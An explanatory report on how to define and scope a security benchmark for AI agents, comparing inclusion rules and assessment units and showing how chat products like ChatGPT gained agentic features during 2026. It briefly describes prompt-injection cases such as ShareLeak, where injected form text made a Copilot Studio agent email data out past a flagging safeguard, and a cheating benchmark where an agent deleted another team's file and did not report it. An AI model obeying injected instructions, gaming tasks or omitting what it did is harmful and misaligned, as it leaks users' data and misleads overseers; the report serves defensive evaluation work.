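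This makes sense for an index of the most influential general-purpose agents, but a security benchmark should not copy it. Coding agents often run commands on a programmer's machine, where they can reach passwords and source code, and few products give an attacker more access. A coding tool missing from the Index may also still be an agent.

The impact tests are a reasonable way to limit the work, but they favour large companies. A little-used agent from a company worth $1 billion passes automatically, while an independent project with 19,000 stars and few searches fails. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller or newer agents may bring risks that their Index does not capture.

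Adversa AI's requirement for public evidence keeps a product off the list if no outsider has examined it, however dangerous it may be. The requirement is hard to avoid, because a scorecard that relies on public documents can't cover a product that nobody has documented. The company also balances its sample across classes of agent, so even a product that meets every condition may not appear.

The table shows how the rules would apply to five invented products. Each product is public, popular and well documented, and its developer is large enough for the Index.

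| Product | Risk Quadrant | 2025 Index | External-state test | Interface study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office agent that manages calendars, email and files | In | In | In | In |
| Study planner with memory but no tools | In on the count, out if "purely chat-based" | Out | Out | Out |
| Research tool that only searches and summarises papers | In | Out | Out | In |
| Agent that only writes and runs code | In | Out | In | In |
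| Office agent that runs in the background, with no interface | In | In | In | Out |

All four rules agree on only one of the five products. A claim such as "most agents lack a sandbox" could therefore be true of one list and false of another, even if neither research team made a mistake.

### A cutoff or a scale

People who treat agency as a matter of degree still have to decide the difficult cases when they compile a list. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a 2026 governance framework written for a large enterprise, ranks AI systems on five levels of capability. It describes systems at the second level as ones that "may qualify as AI agents" and those at the third as "unequivocally AI agents". Someone using this framework to compile a list would still have to decide, product by product, which second-level systems to include.

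The choice of scale matters even more. Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish autonomy, meaning how far an agent is designed to work without its user, from agency, meaning its capacity to carry out intentional actions. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency but may run all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy. Another agent may have many tools but stop often to ask its user for feedback. A benchmark that set its cutoff by autonomy alone could include the first agent and leave out the second. That would be the wrong result for a security benchmark, because an attacker gains almost nothing by taking over an agent that can only use a calculator.

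A product's autonomy also changes as people use it in different ways. Staufer and colleagues place Claude Code anywhere from level 1, when it only makes plans, to level 4, when the user has switched on automatic approval. They place chat assistants at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at levels 3 to 5 in deep research. The Index's minimum of level 2 must refer to the highest level a product can reach, since several of the products it includes often run below that level.

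Levels are more useful after a product is on the list. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent because regulators and carmakers already use them. The comparison is fair, since regulators can use a car's level to decide which safeguards to require but don't need it to decide whether the vehicle is a car.

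Another option is to sort products by what their tools can do. At a workshop that NIST helped host, about 140 experts discussed several ways to classify agents' tools, including by function, type of access and risk. The questions about access included whether a tool can reach outside resources and whether a developer can give it write permission.

A simple version would have three tiers, borrowed from file permissions: read, write and execute. The meeting agent reads the calendar and inbox, and it writes when it moves an event or sends an email. A coding agent can execute commands, which usually lets it read and write whatever the user's account can reach. A reviewer can often find these facts in a product's documentation, so tiers are easier to apply than a judgement about how independent the product is.

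The tiers do not rank harm well, though. Reading a file of passwords is far more serious than writing to a shared shopping list. Moving a meeting and sending an email both count as writing, but the user can undo only the first. A benchmark that admitted only products in the write tier would repeat the mistake about read-only agents, and one that admitted every product in the read tier would include tools that only look up the weather. Like autonomy levels, the tiers are better for describing products than for choosing them. Adversa AI uses a similar idea this way, grading file access and code execution separately when it estimates how much damage an admitted product could do.

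Whatever the cutoff, it will need revision. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, compiled the Index's first edition, which covered 67 systems from 2024. They took four characteristics from earlier work by Alan Chan and colleagues (2023):

- underspecification, or reaching a goal without precise instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact, or affecting the world with little or no human involvement
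- goal-directedness, or behaving as if in pursuit of a particular objective
- long-term planning

The first edition set no number for any of these, but left out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold a conversation, follow custom instructions and search the web. This excluded several business assistants, including Taskade and Talkdesk. ChatGPT-4o probably seemed a natural comparison in 2024, when most readers knew roughly what ChatGPT could do. But OpenAI then added agentic tools to ChatGPT, which became an entry in the 2025 Index. If the old rule had stayed in force with "ChatGPT" as the comparison, the threshold for inclusion would have risen as OpenAI updated the product.

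The 2025 edition replaced the comparison with fixed tests, such as three tool calls and write access. Fixed tests can also become outdated. Requiring three tool calls in a row will soon exclude almost no products, if it still excludes any. Tabassi and colleagues warn that definitions tied to the current state of the art can lock evaluators into outdated ideas. Tests of what a product can access should stay useful longer than tests of how impressive it is.

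### Ordinary software sold as an agent

A benchmark could use a simpler rule and include any product marketed as an agent. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) deliberately did this in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* to study how the technology industry uses the term. They collected 102 consumer products that sellers or directories described as AI agents, without requiring any of them to act. They call such products "marketed-as-agentic" and reserve "operationally agentic" for systems with at least some of the working properties of an agent, such as acting in an environment or carrying out several steps.

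They then recorded what each product was advertised to do. Information retrieval came up for 98 of the 102 products and recommendations for 44. The examples under recommendations include Netflix and Spotify's AI DJ. Only 36 products were advertised as automating tasks, and 18 as operating an interface or carrying out commands. These two groups could overlap, so at least 48 products, nearly half, were advertised as doing neither.

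These are counts of marketing claims, and some of the 48 products may do more than advertised. The sample also excludes developer tools, such as the code editor Cursor, many of which plainly do act. The proportion would probably be different in a sample of business software. Still, a security benchmark that accepted the label could compare a film recommender with a program that controls a browser.

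Some of this confusion reflects real disagreement. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers emphasise different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed script to file an expense claim could satisfy OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

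Other cases look less innocent. The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection regulator, sued Air AI, which had advertised "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace human customer service staff. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says this may be the first consumer protection case to allege deceptive marketing of agentic AI. Air AI settled in March 2026 and was banned from marketing business opportunities (National Law Review, *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges*, 2026). MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reports a judgment of $18 million, most of it suspended because the company and its operators could not pay.

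This case is limited evidence about what counts as an agent. It ended in a settlement rather than a court finding, and the charges centred on promises about earnings, business growth and refunds. Nobody established whether Air AI's product met any technical definition of an agent. Even so, a case like this is more useful to a benchmark than a consultancy's estimate of how many "agents" on the market are fake, because it identifies a product and the specific claims made for it. Such an estimate depends on the consultancy's own definition of an agent, which is what is in dispute.

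A product can also be an agent without being called one. A company may call its product an assistant, a copilot or a chatbot and still give it tools that send messages or change files. A benchmark built by searching only for the word "agent" would miss it.

### A rule for a security benchmark

A rule that combines the most useful parts of these would include any product whose model can choose to call a tool that changes external state or reads private information. The criterion that the model chooses its tools comes from the Index and NIST, and the one about external state from NIST. The clause about private information covers the read-only agents that both rules would miss.

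This rule admits the office agent, the coding-only agent, the email assistant that waits for approval, and the agent that can read network settings but not change them. It excludes the study planner and the calculator because neither has a tool that does anything of consequence. It also excludes the automatic reply program because the model does not control what happens to its text. It would exclude a film recommender unless the recommender's model could call a consequential tool on its own. The rule does not require memory, a minimum number of steps or a particular level of autonomy, but a benchmark should record all three for the products it admits.

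The main objection is that the rule is broad. Any assistant that can look at a user's calendar would qualify, so the list would mix simple products with very powerful ones. The Index's stricter tests produce a shorter list of more similar products, which are easier to compare. That may be better for a benchmark that ranks general-purpose agents. But for a benchmark meant to warn buyers, omitting a product that can leak a mailbox is a worse mistake than including one that turns out to be fairly harmless. If the list grows too long, its compilers can shorten it with an adoption threshold, as long as they state the number and don't present it as a test of agency.

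Whoever compiles the list must also put in writing whether fetching a web page counts as changing external state, and should apply the same answer to every product. A tool that only fetches public pages does not read private information, and most people would not say that it changes anything, but Paul's attack on Claude showed that fetching a page can also send private information out.

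## Deciding what is scored: a model, a product, a builder or a customer's build

Microsoft Copilot Studio is an agent builder. A new account has no agent that could send an email or read a file. Once a customer connects a mailbox and a sales database, the account may run an agent that starts whenever a message arrives, looks up the sender and replies. A rule that admits products by their tools would exclude the new account and include the finished agent, even though both are called Copilot Studio.

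Whoever compiles a benchmark has to choose the unit of assessment, the thing that receives a score, before classifying any product, because a rule about tools can't be applied without knowing whose tools to look at. The usual options are a model, a finished product, a builder, and the agent that one customer has built.

### Models and products

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which scores models, in December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, and each report covers one model. Some of the benchmarks measure how easily a jailbreak gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating, runs 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

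*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a buyer can infer very little about how often a model cheats from the fact that Google made it. A company's name can be somewhat informative, since the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a benchmark with a single entry for "Gemini" would have to report one of Google's two rates or an average that is accurate for neither model.

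Giving every model the same tasks is a good way to compare models, but it leaves out much of what a buyer gets. An agent can delete another team's file only if the product lets it delete files. Wei and colleagues found that attacks on the same Claude model succeeded more often in one agent framework than in another. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation covering only the model may give buyers false assurance. Gray Swan lists its results by model, but Faisal's headline refers to "OpenAI and Anthropic Agents", which readers could easily take to mean products such as ChatGPT or Claude Code.

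*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) advises buyers to treat the agent, not the model, as the unit of risk, and to judge each product separately from its vendor. Its scorecard for finished products, the AI Risk Quadrant, rates Microsoft Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot very differently. The ratings come from Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* and *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks*.

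| | Copilot Studio | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface, A (1 to 10) | 7.52 | 5.72 |
| Blast radius, B (1 to 10) | 6.25 | 5.38 |
| Defence controls, D (0 to 15) | 8 | 5 |
| Composite score | 6.79 | 4.56 |
| Quadrant | Fortified Leaders | Exposed Giants |

The attack surface is the set of ways in which an attacker can reach and influence the agent, and the blast radius is the damage a compromised agent could do. Adversa AI combines the three numbers as follows:

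Score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

When D is exactly 7, the score equals the blast radius. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7. Copilot Studio is easier to attack than Microsoft 365 Copilot and could do more damage, but it scores higher because its defences score above 7. The composite score therefore reflects how much capability a company could reasonably adopt given the protection that comes with it, not how safe the agent is.

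Product scores are incomplete too, because they don't account for the model. Nine of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index let customers choose among models from different providers. Switching such a product from a model like Neon to one like Flash could make it far more likely to cheat, even if all its permissions and approval settings stayed the same. An entry for a product should therefore name the model that was running, or state that the score covers only the product's tools and controls.

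### Why builders get in and frameworks stay out

A development framework is a code library for programmers writing their own agents. The Index excludes frameworks because they require software engineering. Both the Index and the Risk Quadrant include builders. The Risk Quadrant covers finished products that customers can deploy as they are or customise first.

A framework and a builder may do similar technical work, but for scoring they differ in how much the supplier still controls once the agent is running. With a framework, the programmer picks the model, writes the tools, sets the permissions and decides which computer the agent runs on, so the supplier has no standard agent to score. The supplier of a hosted builder usually runs customers' agents on its own servers, and can give all of them the same sign-in system, activity log and closed environment for running code. A reviewer can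 examine these shared parts.

HubSpot's Breeze is a builder in which customers make agents by filling in a template instead of writing code. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, but customers can change this, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agent, and customers have no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves.

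The line between builders and frameworks is sometimes unclear. The Index lists n8n as a builder because it has a visual canvas for assembling agents, although n8n also publishes the code of its agent framework. There is also a good argument for testing frameworks, since a flaw in a popular one could affect every agent built with it. Testers can do this by building a reference agent in the framework and attacking it. The score then applies to that agent, and the testers have to publish the agent's model, tools and permissions with the result.

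### One builder under two rules

For platforms that create agents, Staufer and colleagues described the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure, and also recorded default settings. Adversa AI scores the product in its documented default configuration, before the customer changes any setting. The product's profile lists safeguards that the customer must switch on or pay extra for, but these are not supposed to raise its score.

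Both lists include Copilot Studio. The table shows how each rule would treat some of its features.

| Feature | Most capable agent readily configured | Documented default |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on a new email and acts without approval | Counts | Counts |
| Memory between sessions | Counts if customers can readily add it | Does not count, because it is off |
| Policies that block risky connections to other services | Recorded as an option | Earns no credit until switched on |
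| Outside service that detects attacks as they happen | Recorded as an option | Earns no credit until switched on |

The two rules give the same result for autonomy. Staufer and colleagues place agents deployed from Copilot Studio at levels 3 to 5, because an event such as a new email can start them without anyone involved. The rules give different results for memory and safeguards. The Index's rule for memory could make the product look more powerful, and a careless reader of the Index might assume that every available safeguard is on.

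A security benchmark can use both rules for different purposes. It should decide whether to include a builder based on the most capable agent that customers can readily build with it, because an empty account would fail any test for tools. It should score the builder's protections by their default settings, since many customers will leave them unchanged.

"Default" is harder to define for a builder than for an ordinary product. Copilot Studio's agents reach Outlook, SharePoint and other services only through connections that a customer sets up. Adversa AI's profile is based on an agent that already has such connections, and much of its evidence comes from attacks on agents that have them. In one attack, ShareLeak, the security company Capsule Security entered malicious instructions into a SharePoint form. The agent followed them and emailed data from a SharePoint list to an outsider. A safety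 mechanism flagged the attack but did not stop it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026.

ShareLeak is evidence about Copilot Studio itself, because the platform's own safeguard failed. But the agent leaked the data through an email tool, so an agent without one could not have leaked it the same way. The profile is therefore best read as the score of a typical well-connected build with default protections.

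The profile may not follow the default rule either. It gives Copilot Studio 2 points out of 3 for controls on actions, although it says administrators must switch on the main policies themselves. It also gives 2 out of 3 for monitoring, a score that requires active monitoring, while noting that alerts about strange behaviour are off by default. The scoring guide is part of the problem, because it awards 2 points for approval workflows that are merely "configurable".

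The next table applies Adversa AI's formula to two other readings, with the attack surface and blast radius unchanged. In the first, action controls and monitoring each lose one point. In the last, a hypothetical customer strengthens the checks on what enters and leaves the agent and earns one extra point for each.

| Reading of Copilot Studio | Defence controls | Composite score | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
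| Stricter about defaults | 6 | 5.71 | Exposed Giants |
| As published | 8 | 6.79 | Fortified Leaders |
| Strengthened by the customer | 10 | 7.86 | Fortified Leaders |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.15 points, nearly as large as the gap between Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These figures are only rough, because a real customer's changes would probably affect the attack surface too. Even so, this product can land in a different quadrant depending on what a reviewer counts as "default".

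Adversa AI scores a product's default configuration, with one deliberate exception. If a user can turn off approvals in a single step, the product gets at most 1 point for action controls, even if approvals are on when it ships. An option to bypass protections therefore lowers the score, even though protections that users have to turn on don't raise it. This bias is sensible for a security score because users often do turn approvals off, but it means "default configuration" doesn't fully describe what the company scores.

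Defaults also change and can differ between plans, as with Claude Code's automatic vetting of actions, so a score for "Claude Code as shipped" needs a date and plan name.

### The agent a customer actually runs

Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) describes ten mistakes that the company commonly finds in its customers' agents. These include sharing an agent too widely, letting people use it without signing in, giving it excessive privileges and letting it run risky actions. Microsoft has a commercial reason to publicise these mistakes, since the post shows how to find them with its own security product, Defender. But it also admits that agents on its platform can be unsafe because of how customers set them up, which a score for the platform alone would not reflect.

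An assistant for holiday rules and an agent that can change the payroll may be made with the same builder, but they carry very different risks. If the holiday assistant could only read a single folder, it would get 1 point out of 4 for file access on Adversa AI's scale and none for the other five parts of the blast radius. That works out at 0.375, which the rules raise to the minimum of 1. Copilot Studio's published score is 6.25, and an agent that can change salaries should score much closer to that.

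The composite score would be misleading here. With a defence score of 8, the holiday assistant could get at most about 1.1, and Adversa AI labels anything below 3 "critical risk" in its reading guide. The company designed the composite to penalise agents that can do little, so a firm comparing its own builds should look at the attack surface, blast radius and defences separately.

Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring platform products twice, once as the vendor ships them and once as the customer has configured them. This is good advice, although the published profile of Copilot Studio gives only one score. A public benchmark can't cover every customer's agent, and most companies wouldn't want theirs examined. It can include a few reference builds, such as one that only reads and one that also sends email, and a method that customers can apply to their own builds.

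Customers would have to repeat the test, because a score applies to the agent as it stood on the day it was tested. Neelou and colleagues describe how automated workflows grow over months as staff add connections and exceptions, until nobody understands the whole workflow.

### Where the agent ends

After choosing what to score, testers still need to know which events count as the agent's doing. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from China Mobile, gives an unusually full answer. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but it is not itself a standard. Drafts last at most six months, and this one expires on 6 January 2027. According to its status note, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

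The draft defines the agent under test very broadly, including the model, the memory, the planner, the software that runs tools, third-party plugins, the permission system, the operating system and the database. Inputs are all outside data that can enter the agent and change how it works, including what people type, documents it looks up, tool results and messages from other agents. Old memories and the results of earlier steps also count when the agent reuses them.

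On the output side, the draft counts the agent's answers, its plans, whatever it saves to long-term memory, and everything it does through tools.

For the meeting agent, the inputs would include a hostile calendar invitation and a false memory from last week. The outputs would include an email that forwards the user's inbox to a stranger, and also the act of saving the false memory, even though that changes nothing outside the product. Memory can still be left out of the inclusion rule, because the draft describes what to test in an agent that testers have already accepted.

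The draft excludes random data from outside networks that testers cannot trace or reproduce, so a browser agent would face prepared web pages rather than the live web. This makes tests fairer because two agents can receive exactly the same attack. It also makes them less realistic, since a good result doesn't show how either agent would cope with pages that change while it is reading them.

The wide boundary also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. If a customer installs a faulty plugin, the score falls even though the agent's supplier changed nothing. That is the right result for a test of the customer's build, but a comparison of suppliers' products should give every agent the same plugins, or only those it ships with.

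Chen's slides, also titled *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, report trial results for two agents. OpenClaw scored 9.09 out of 100 and Hermes scored 57.06. The printed weights for the four parts of the score add up to 102%, but that error is too small to explain the gap. More important, the slides give each agent's version number but not the model it ran. The model accounts for 23 points of the weighting, and the slides attribute OpenClaw's low score partly to "severe failures in foundation model alignment". OpenClaw can run with different models, and the choice made a large difference in the attacks by Wei and colleagues. Some of the points OpenClaw earned, and many of those it lost, therefore depend on a model that readers can't identify.

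### Signs of the wrong unit

A common mistake is to credit a platform's safeguards to agents that don't inherit them. Neelou and colleagues say that platforms for building customer-service and voice agents tend to have strong defences, but that the agents customers build on them inherit none. That seems too sweeping as a general rule, because Copilot Studio's isolated environment for running code and its built-in detection of injected instructions also protect customers' agents, though ShareLeak showed the limits of the detection. Its policies restricting connections have no effect until an administrator turns them on. A reviewer can check each safeguard by creating a new agent, leaving the settings unchanged, and seeing whether the safeguard works.

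A benchmark can also score a whole company by mistake. This happens when a product's score rises because its maker passed an audit, even though the product hasn't changed. Security certificates such as SOC 2 mostly concern how a company runs its systems and controls its staff's access. When Neelou and colleagues excluded monitoring, they found almost no correlation between vendors' certificates and their agents' defences.

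A builder's nearly perfect score should also be checked, because the reviewer may have tested the builder before connecting any tools. A builder without tools can't take forbidden actions, so it would pass every test for them, as a chat-only tool would. The reviewer should connect a mailbox, plant a hostile email in it and run the test again.

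## Classifying chat products

The leading chat apps now do more than chat. ChatGPT can search the web, run code, remember its users and look through their email, all from the same message box. Anyone who wants to leave chat-only products off a list therefore has to check what each product can do, because the message box doesn't show it.

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in reply to the NIST consultation. They strictly define a "pure chatbot" as one that only replies to messages and has "no tools, memory, or external interactions". A person supplies everything it reads and must read each answer to get any value from it, so someone is always checking. Its output reaches another AI system only if a person copies it there.

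Hayum and colleagues add in their footnotes that a chatbot "potentially crosses the boundary" when it gains web search, code execution or a connection to memory. They don't say which of these additions make it an agent. A chatbot that remembers its user's name is no longer a pure chatbot, but it still can't change anything outside the conversation. Many products fall into this middle group, and reviewers need a way to sort them.

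### Five checks

These questions will place most chat products:

1. Can the product write anywhere outside the chat?
2. Does the model choose its own tools?
3. Does the product act between the user's messages?
4. Does it remember anything from one session to the next?
5. Which of these features are on by default?

A product does more than chat if it can change something outside the conversation. Reviewers should check for the change itself, because a model's reply is poor evidence of what the model did. For example, they can ask the product to add an event to a test calendar and then open the calendar to see whether the event is there.

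Anyone classifying a chat product should also check how it displays answers. Some chat interfaces load pictures from addresses that the model writes. An injected instruction can make the model put private details into such an address, and the interface then sends them to the attacker's server when it fetches the picture. This can happen without the model calling a tool. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* describes image rendering as the main channel by which untrusted output from ChatGPT reaches outside servers. OpenAI filters the addresses, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around the filter. A product with this weakness may still count as chat-only, but its entry should record the weakness.

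The second question is whether a model decides what to do or software follows a fixed sequence. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has been able to show available restaurant tables in the chat, and the user selects one to book it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The booking changes something outside the chat, but the user chooses it, unlike when a model fills in the booking form itself. For each tool the model can choose, reviewers should note what the tool can read, because read-only tools can leak data too.

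Whether a chat product can act between a user's messages matters because nobody may be watching when hostile text arrives. Free users of ChatGPT can now schedule up to three tasks, each running at most once a day. Plus and Pro subscribers can create tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, so an outsider can trigger one by sending an email. OpenAI pauses any action that needs approval until the user has reviewed it, but the model will already have read the email by then.

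Memory is usually easy to test. A reviewer can tell the product an unusual fact, open a new conversation and ask about it. Who can add to the memory also matters. Adversa AI reports that a hostile document can make ChatGPT save a memory without the user's consent.

A chat product's default capabilities can be hard to determine. Web browsing, code execution and memory are on by default in the consumer version of ChatGPT. Access to Gmail or Google Drive requires the user's permission, yet Adversa AI counts it as part of the default configuration when it concludes that ChatGPT has the full lethal trifecta. Defaults also change. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model with more personalised answers, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the change could increase the product's access to people's lives. Plus and Pro users on the web got the extra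 personalisation first, so for a while the default configuration depended on the user's plan.

### Six products under three rules

The table applies the written rules of the AI Risk Quadrant, the AI Agent Index and NIST to six kinds of chat product. It assumes that each product meets any requirements for popularity and documentation. The second column shows which of the first four checks have a "yes" answer for each product.

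| Product or mode | Yes to | Risk Quadrant | Agent Index | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare text model | None | Out | Out | Out |
| Chat with web search | Chooses tools | In | Out on the written criteria | Out, unless fetching a page counts as a change |
| Chat over a company's documents, with a fixed search | None | Unclear | Out | Out |
| Chat with memory | Remembers | In on the count, out if "purely chat-based" | Out | Out |
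| Chat with email and calendar connectors | Writes outside, chooses tools | In | In, but out if read-only | In, but out if read-only |
| Companion app that messages first | Acts between messages, remembers | In on the count, out if "purely chat-based" | Out | Out |

The rules all give the same result only for the bare text model. Most of the differences come from the Quadrant's two-property minimum. Almost any modern chatbot can break a task into steps, so a bare model already has one property and needs only one more to meet the minimum.

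**Bare text model.** ChatGPT's closest equivalent is a temporary chat, which by default uses no memory, plugins or custom instructions. OpenAI does not list web search among the features it turns off, so a reviewer would have to test for it. People can also run a model on their own computer through a separate chat program. That program needs checking too, because Neelou and colleagues found that an injection that only leaks data from a cloud assistant can, in some of these programs, run code on the host machine.

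**Web search.** The model decides when to search and what to search for, which counts as tool use and brings the Quadrant's count to two. The product also isn't "purely chat-based" in Adversa AI's sense, since Neelou and colleagues class chatbots that can fetch a web address as general assistants. The Index requires write access to a computer, which a search doesn't provide. Under NIST's test, the result depends on whether fetching a page counts as a lasting change.

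The AI Agent Index is not consistent in how it classifies chat products. It includes ChatGPT among its 30 agents, but its entry lists the product's possible actions as text and images returned to the user, which would fail the write-access test. The entry also mentions support for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, which may be how ChatGPT qualified. Anyone who copied the Index's decision without reading its criteria would conclude that a chat product with web search is an agent.

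Chat products that answer questions from company documents usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes an answer. If the search runs the same way every time, the model makes no choices in the search. Adversa AI does not specify whether such a search counts as tool use, so two reviewers could classify the same product differently. If the model runs its own searches, the Quadrant would include the product, and a security benchmark should too, because the model can then choose to read private information.

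**Memory.** Only the Quadrant counts memory, and it could still exclude a chatbot whose only addition is memory, because it excludes purely chat-based products. But Neelou and colleagues regard memory as one of the features that made "just chat" inaccurate, so they might well include such a chatbot.

**Email and calendar.** All three rules count a product as an agent if it can send emails or move meetings. A product that can only read them qualifies only under the Quadrant, which covers any tool use, because the Index and NIST require the ability to make changes. Some connectors are read-only, such as the nine apps OpenAI added in September 2026 that let clinicians search public health data. These apps don't open patients' records, so they are far less sensitive than a tool that reads a mailbox.

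Approval prompts don't affect these verdicts, and it is hard to say in general when users will see one. OpenAI says in its security overview for workspace agents that actions that can change something require human approval by default. Adversa AI reports that ChatGPT's connectors can write without requesting approval each time once the user has granted access. The two documents cover different products, so both could be right, and a reviewer should test each connector separately.

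**Companion app.** Suppose an app remembers that its user had an exam and sends "How did it go?" that evening. ChatGPT Pulse does something similar for more practical purposes, sending an unrequested daily set of cards based on the user's past chats, preferences and feedback (Nairametrics, 2025). Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives sending emails, changing databases and making purchases as examples of autonomous action. Asking the app's own user a question is much less than any of these, though doing so unprompted may seem autonomous. The app still has two properties, memory and breaking tasks into steps.

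The Index and NIST exclude the companion app because it only adds text to its own conversation. If it could also text the user's mother to ask about the exam, it would change something outside the chat and pass NIST's test. It might still fail the Index's test, which also requires three tool calls and some ability to handle new tasks.

The table adds features to a bare model one or two at a time, but real products often have all of them. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude showed that memory and web search together complete the lethal trifecta, though neither would alone. Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in all but one of the general assistants they scored. A reviewer who approves each feature separately could miss the most serious risk in the product.

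### Web search, browser agents and retrieval

The Index puts browser agents in a separate category from chat products with web search. Staufer and colleagues explain that web search in ChatGPT and Claude mainly retrieves and summarises information. Browser agents carry higher risks because they can run in the background, start in response to events, and make transactions directly.

The biggest practical difference between a search tool and a browser agent is probably access to the user's logged-in accounts. A search tool usually reads public pages without logging in. A browser agent often works while the user is signed in to their email, bank and shop, and those sites treat its clicks as the user's own. OpenAI warns, in its account of protecting the Atlas browser, that a successful injection could lead such an agent to forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud. The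 same injected text in a search result would mostly make the answer worse, unless the chatbot also had private information it could leak.

This distinction determines which group a product belongs to, not whether it is an agent, and a product can move between groups. Since August 2026, the browser in ChatGPT Work, the version of ChatGPT for longer tasks, has been able to work on some websites after the user signs in. It asks for confirmation before completing a payment or reservation. A July classification of ChatGPT based on its web search would therefore have needed review a month later.

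NIST excluded retrieval systems "not orchestrated to act autonomously." It gave no separate reason, but the likely one is its test of whether a system can change external state. An assistant that looks up the holiday policy and quotes it changes nothing. If a company connects the same assistant to its payroll and lets it approve leave, the assistant is orchestrated to act and comes within scope, even if it uses the same search.

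Retrieval systems are also exposed to prompt injection, although leaving them out makes sense for a consultation about actions. According to Neelou and colleagues, even the best-defended workplace assistants filter what the user types but do not scan retrieved documents. One malicious file in a shared folder could mislead every employee who asks a related question. If the assistant also loads images from URLs in its answers, the file might cause it to leak other documents without a tool call.

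### When a chat product gains the power to act

Classifications are probably wrong most often because the product changed after it was reviewed. A reviewer finds that a product only chats, the developer later adds a connector or a scheduler, and nobody updates the entry.

ChatGPT shows how quickly this can happen. The Index stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2025, and the Quadrant came out on 3 June 2026. Since then, the Slack connector has gained actions beyond searching, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026). Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported the launch of "dots", personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each dot works on a separate cloud computer, where it can browse the web, and can access over 4,000 apps through plugins. Dots can now shop too, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*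 (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes.

| Date in 2026 | Change to ChatGPT | Check affected |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Slack connector can join channels, set reminders and upload files, if administrators allow it | Writes outside |
| 13 August | Can update some Google Drive files directly, if authorised | Writes outside |
| 25 August | Free users can schedule tasks, and some subscribers' tasks can start on a new email | Acts between messages |
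| 29 September | Dots begin to reach paying users | Writes outside, acts between messages |
| 13 November | Dots can pay with a saved card, initially for some US subscribers | Writes outside |

All of this happened after the evidence for both lists had been collected. The Index was right to include ChatGPT if the purpose is to cover products that can act today, but a reader of the entry would still think ChatGPT only returns text and images.

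OpenAI announced these changes openly, and several come with real safeguards. Before a dot pays, for example, the user sees the merchant, the items and the total, and authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. But the message box looks the same before and after the update, so it doesn't show that the product has gained authority. Neelou and colleagues describe how a single conversation can move from summarising something to carrying it out without a visible permission step. Adversa AI complains that business customers receive such upgrades as features and don't get to make a security decision about them. The company sells agent security, but the dates in the table support its point.

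An outdated exclusion is worse than an outdated entry because readers have no entry to correct. A reader may notice and report an error in ChatGPT's entry, but not the outdated exclusion of a small chat app that was rejected in January because it couldn't take actions and then added a feature for sending emails in June. The benchmark's compilers should therefore keep a dated list of the products they rejected, with the checks that decided each case.

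Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring products again at every major release, once with optional features on and once with them off, and auditing them every quarter. For ChatGPT, it isn't obvious what counts as a major release. OpenAI published updates on 14 days between 10 August and 10 September 2026, and many were about things like stickers or faster loading. It would take less work to read the release notes each month and score the product again only when they list a new connector, a new way to start a task, or a changed default. The full audit could stay quarterly.

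Sometimes a new mode deserves its own entry. The AI Agent Index has a separate entry for ChatGPT's agent mode, *ChatGPT Agent*. Its possible actions include using a browser and a terminal, and its autonomy level is 2 to 4, compared with 1 to 2 for ordinary ChatGPT. Adversa AI also profiles the agent mode separately. Dots should be listed separately too, since many people who chat with ChatGPT will never have one.

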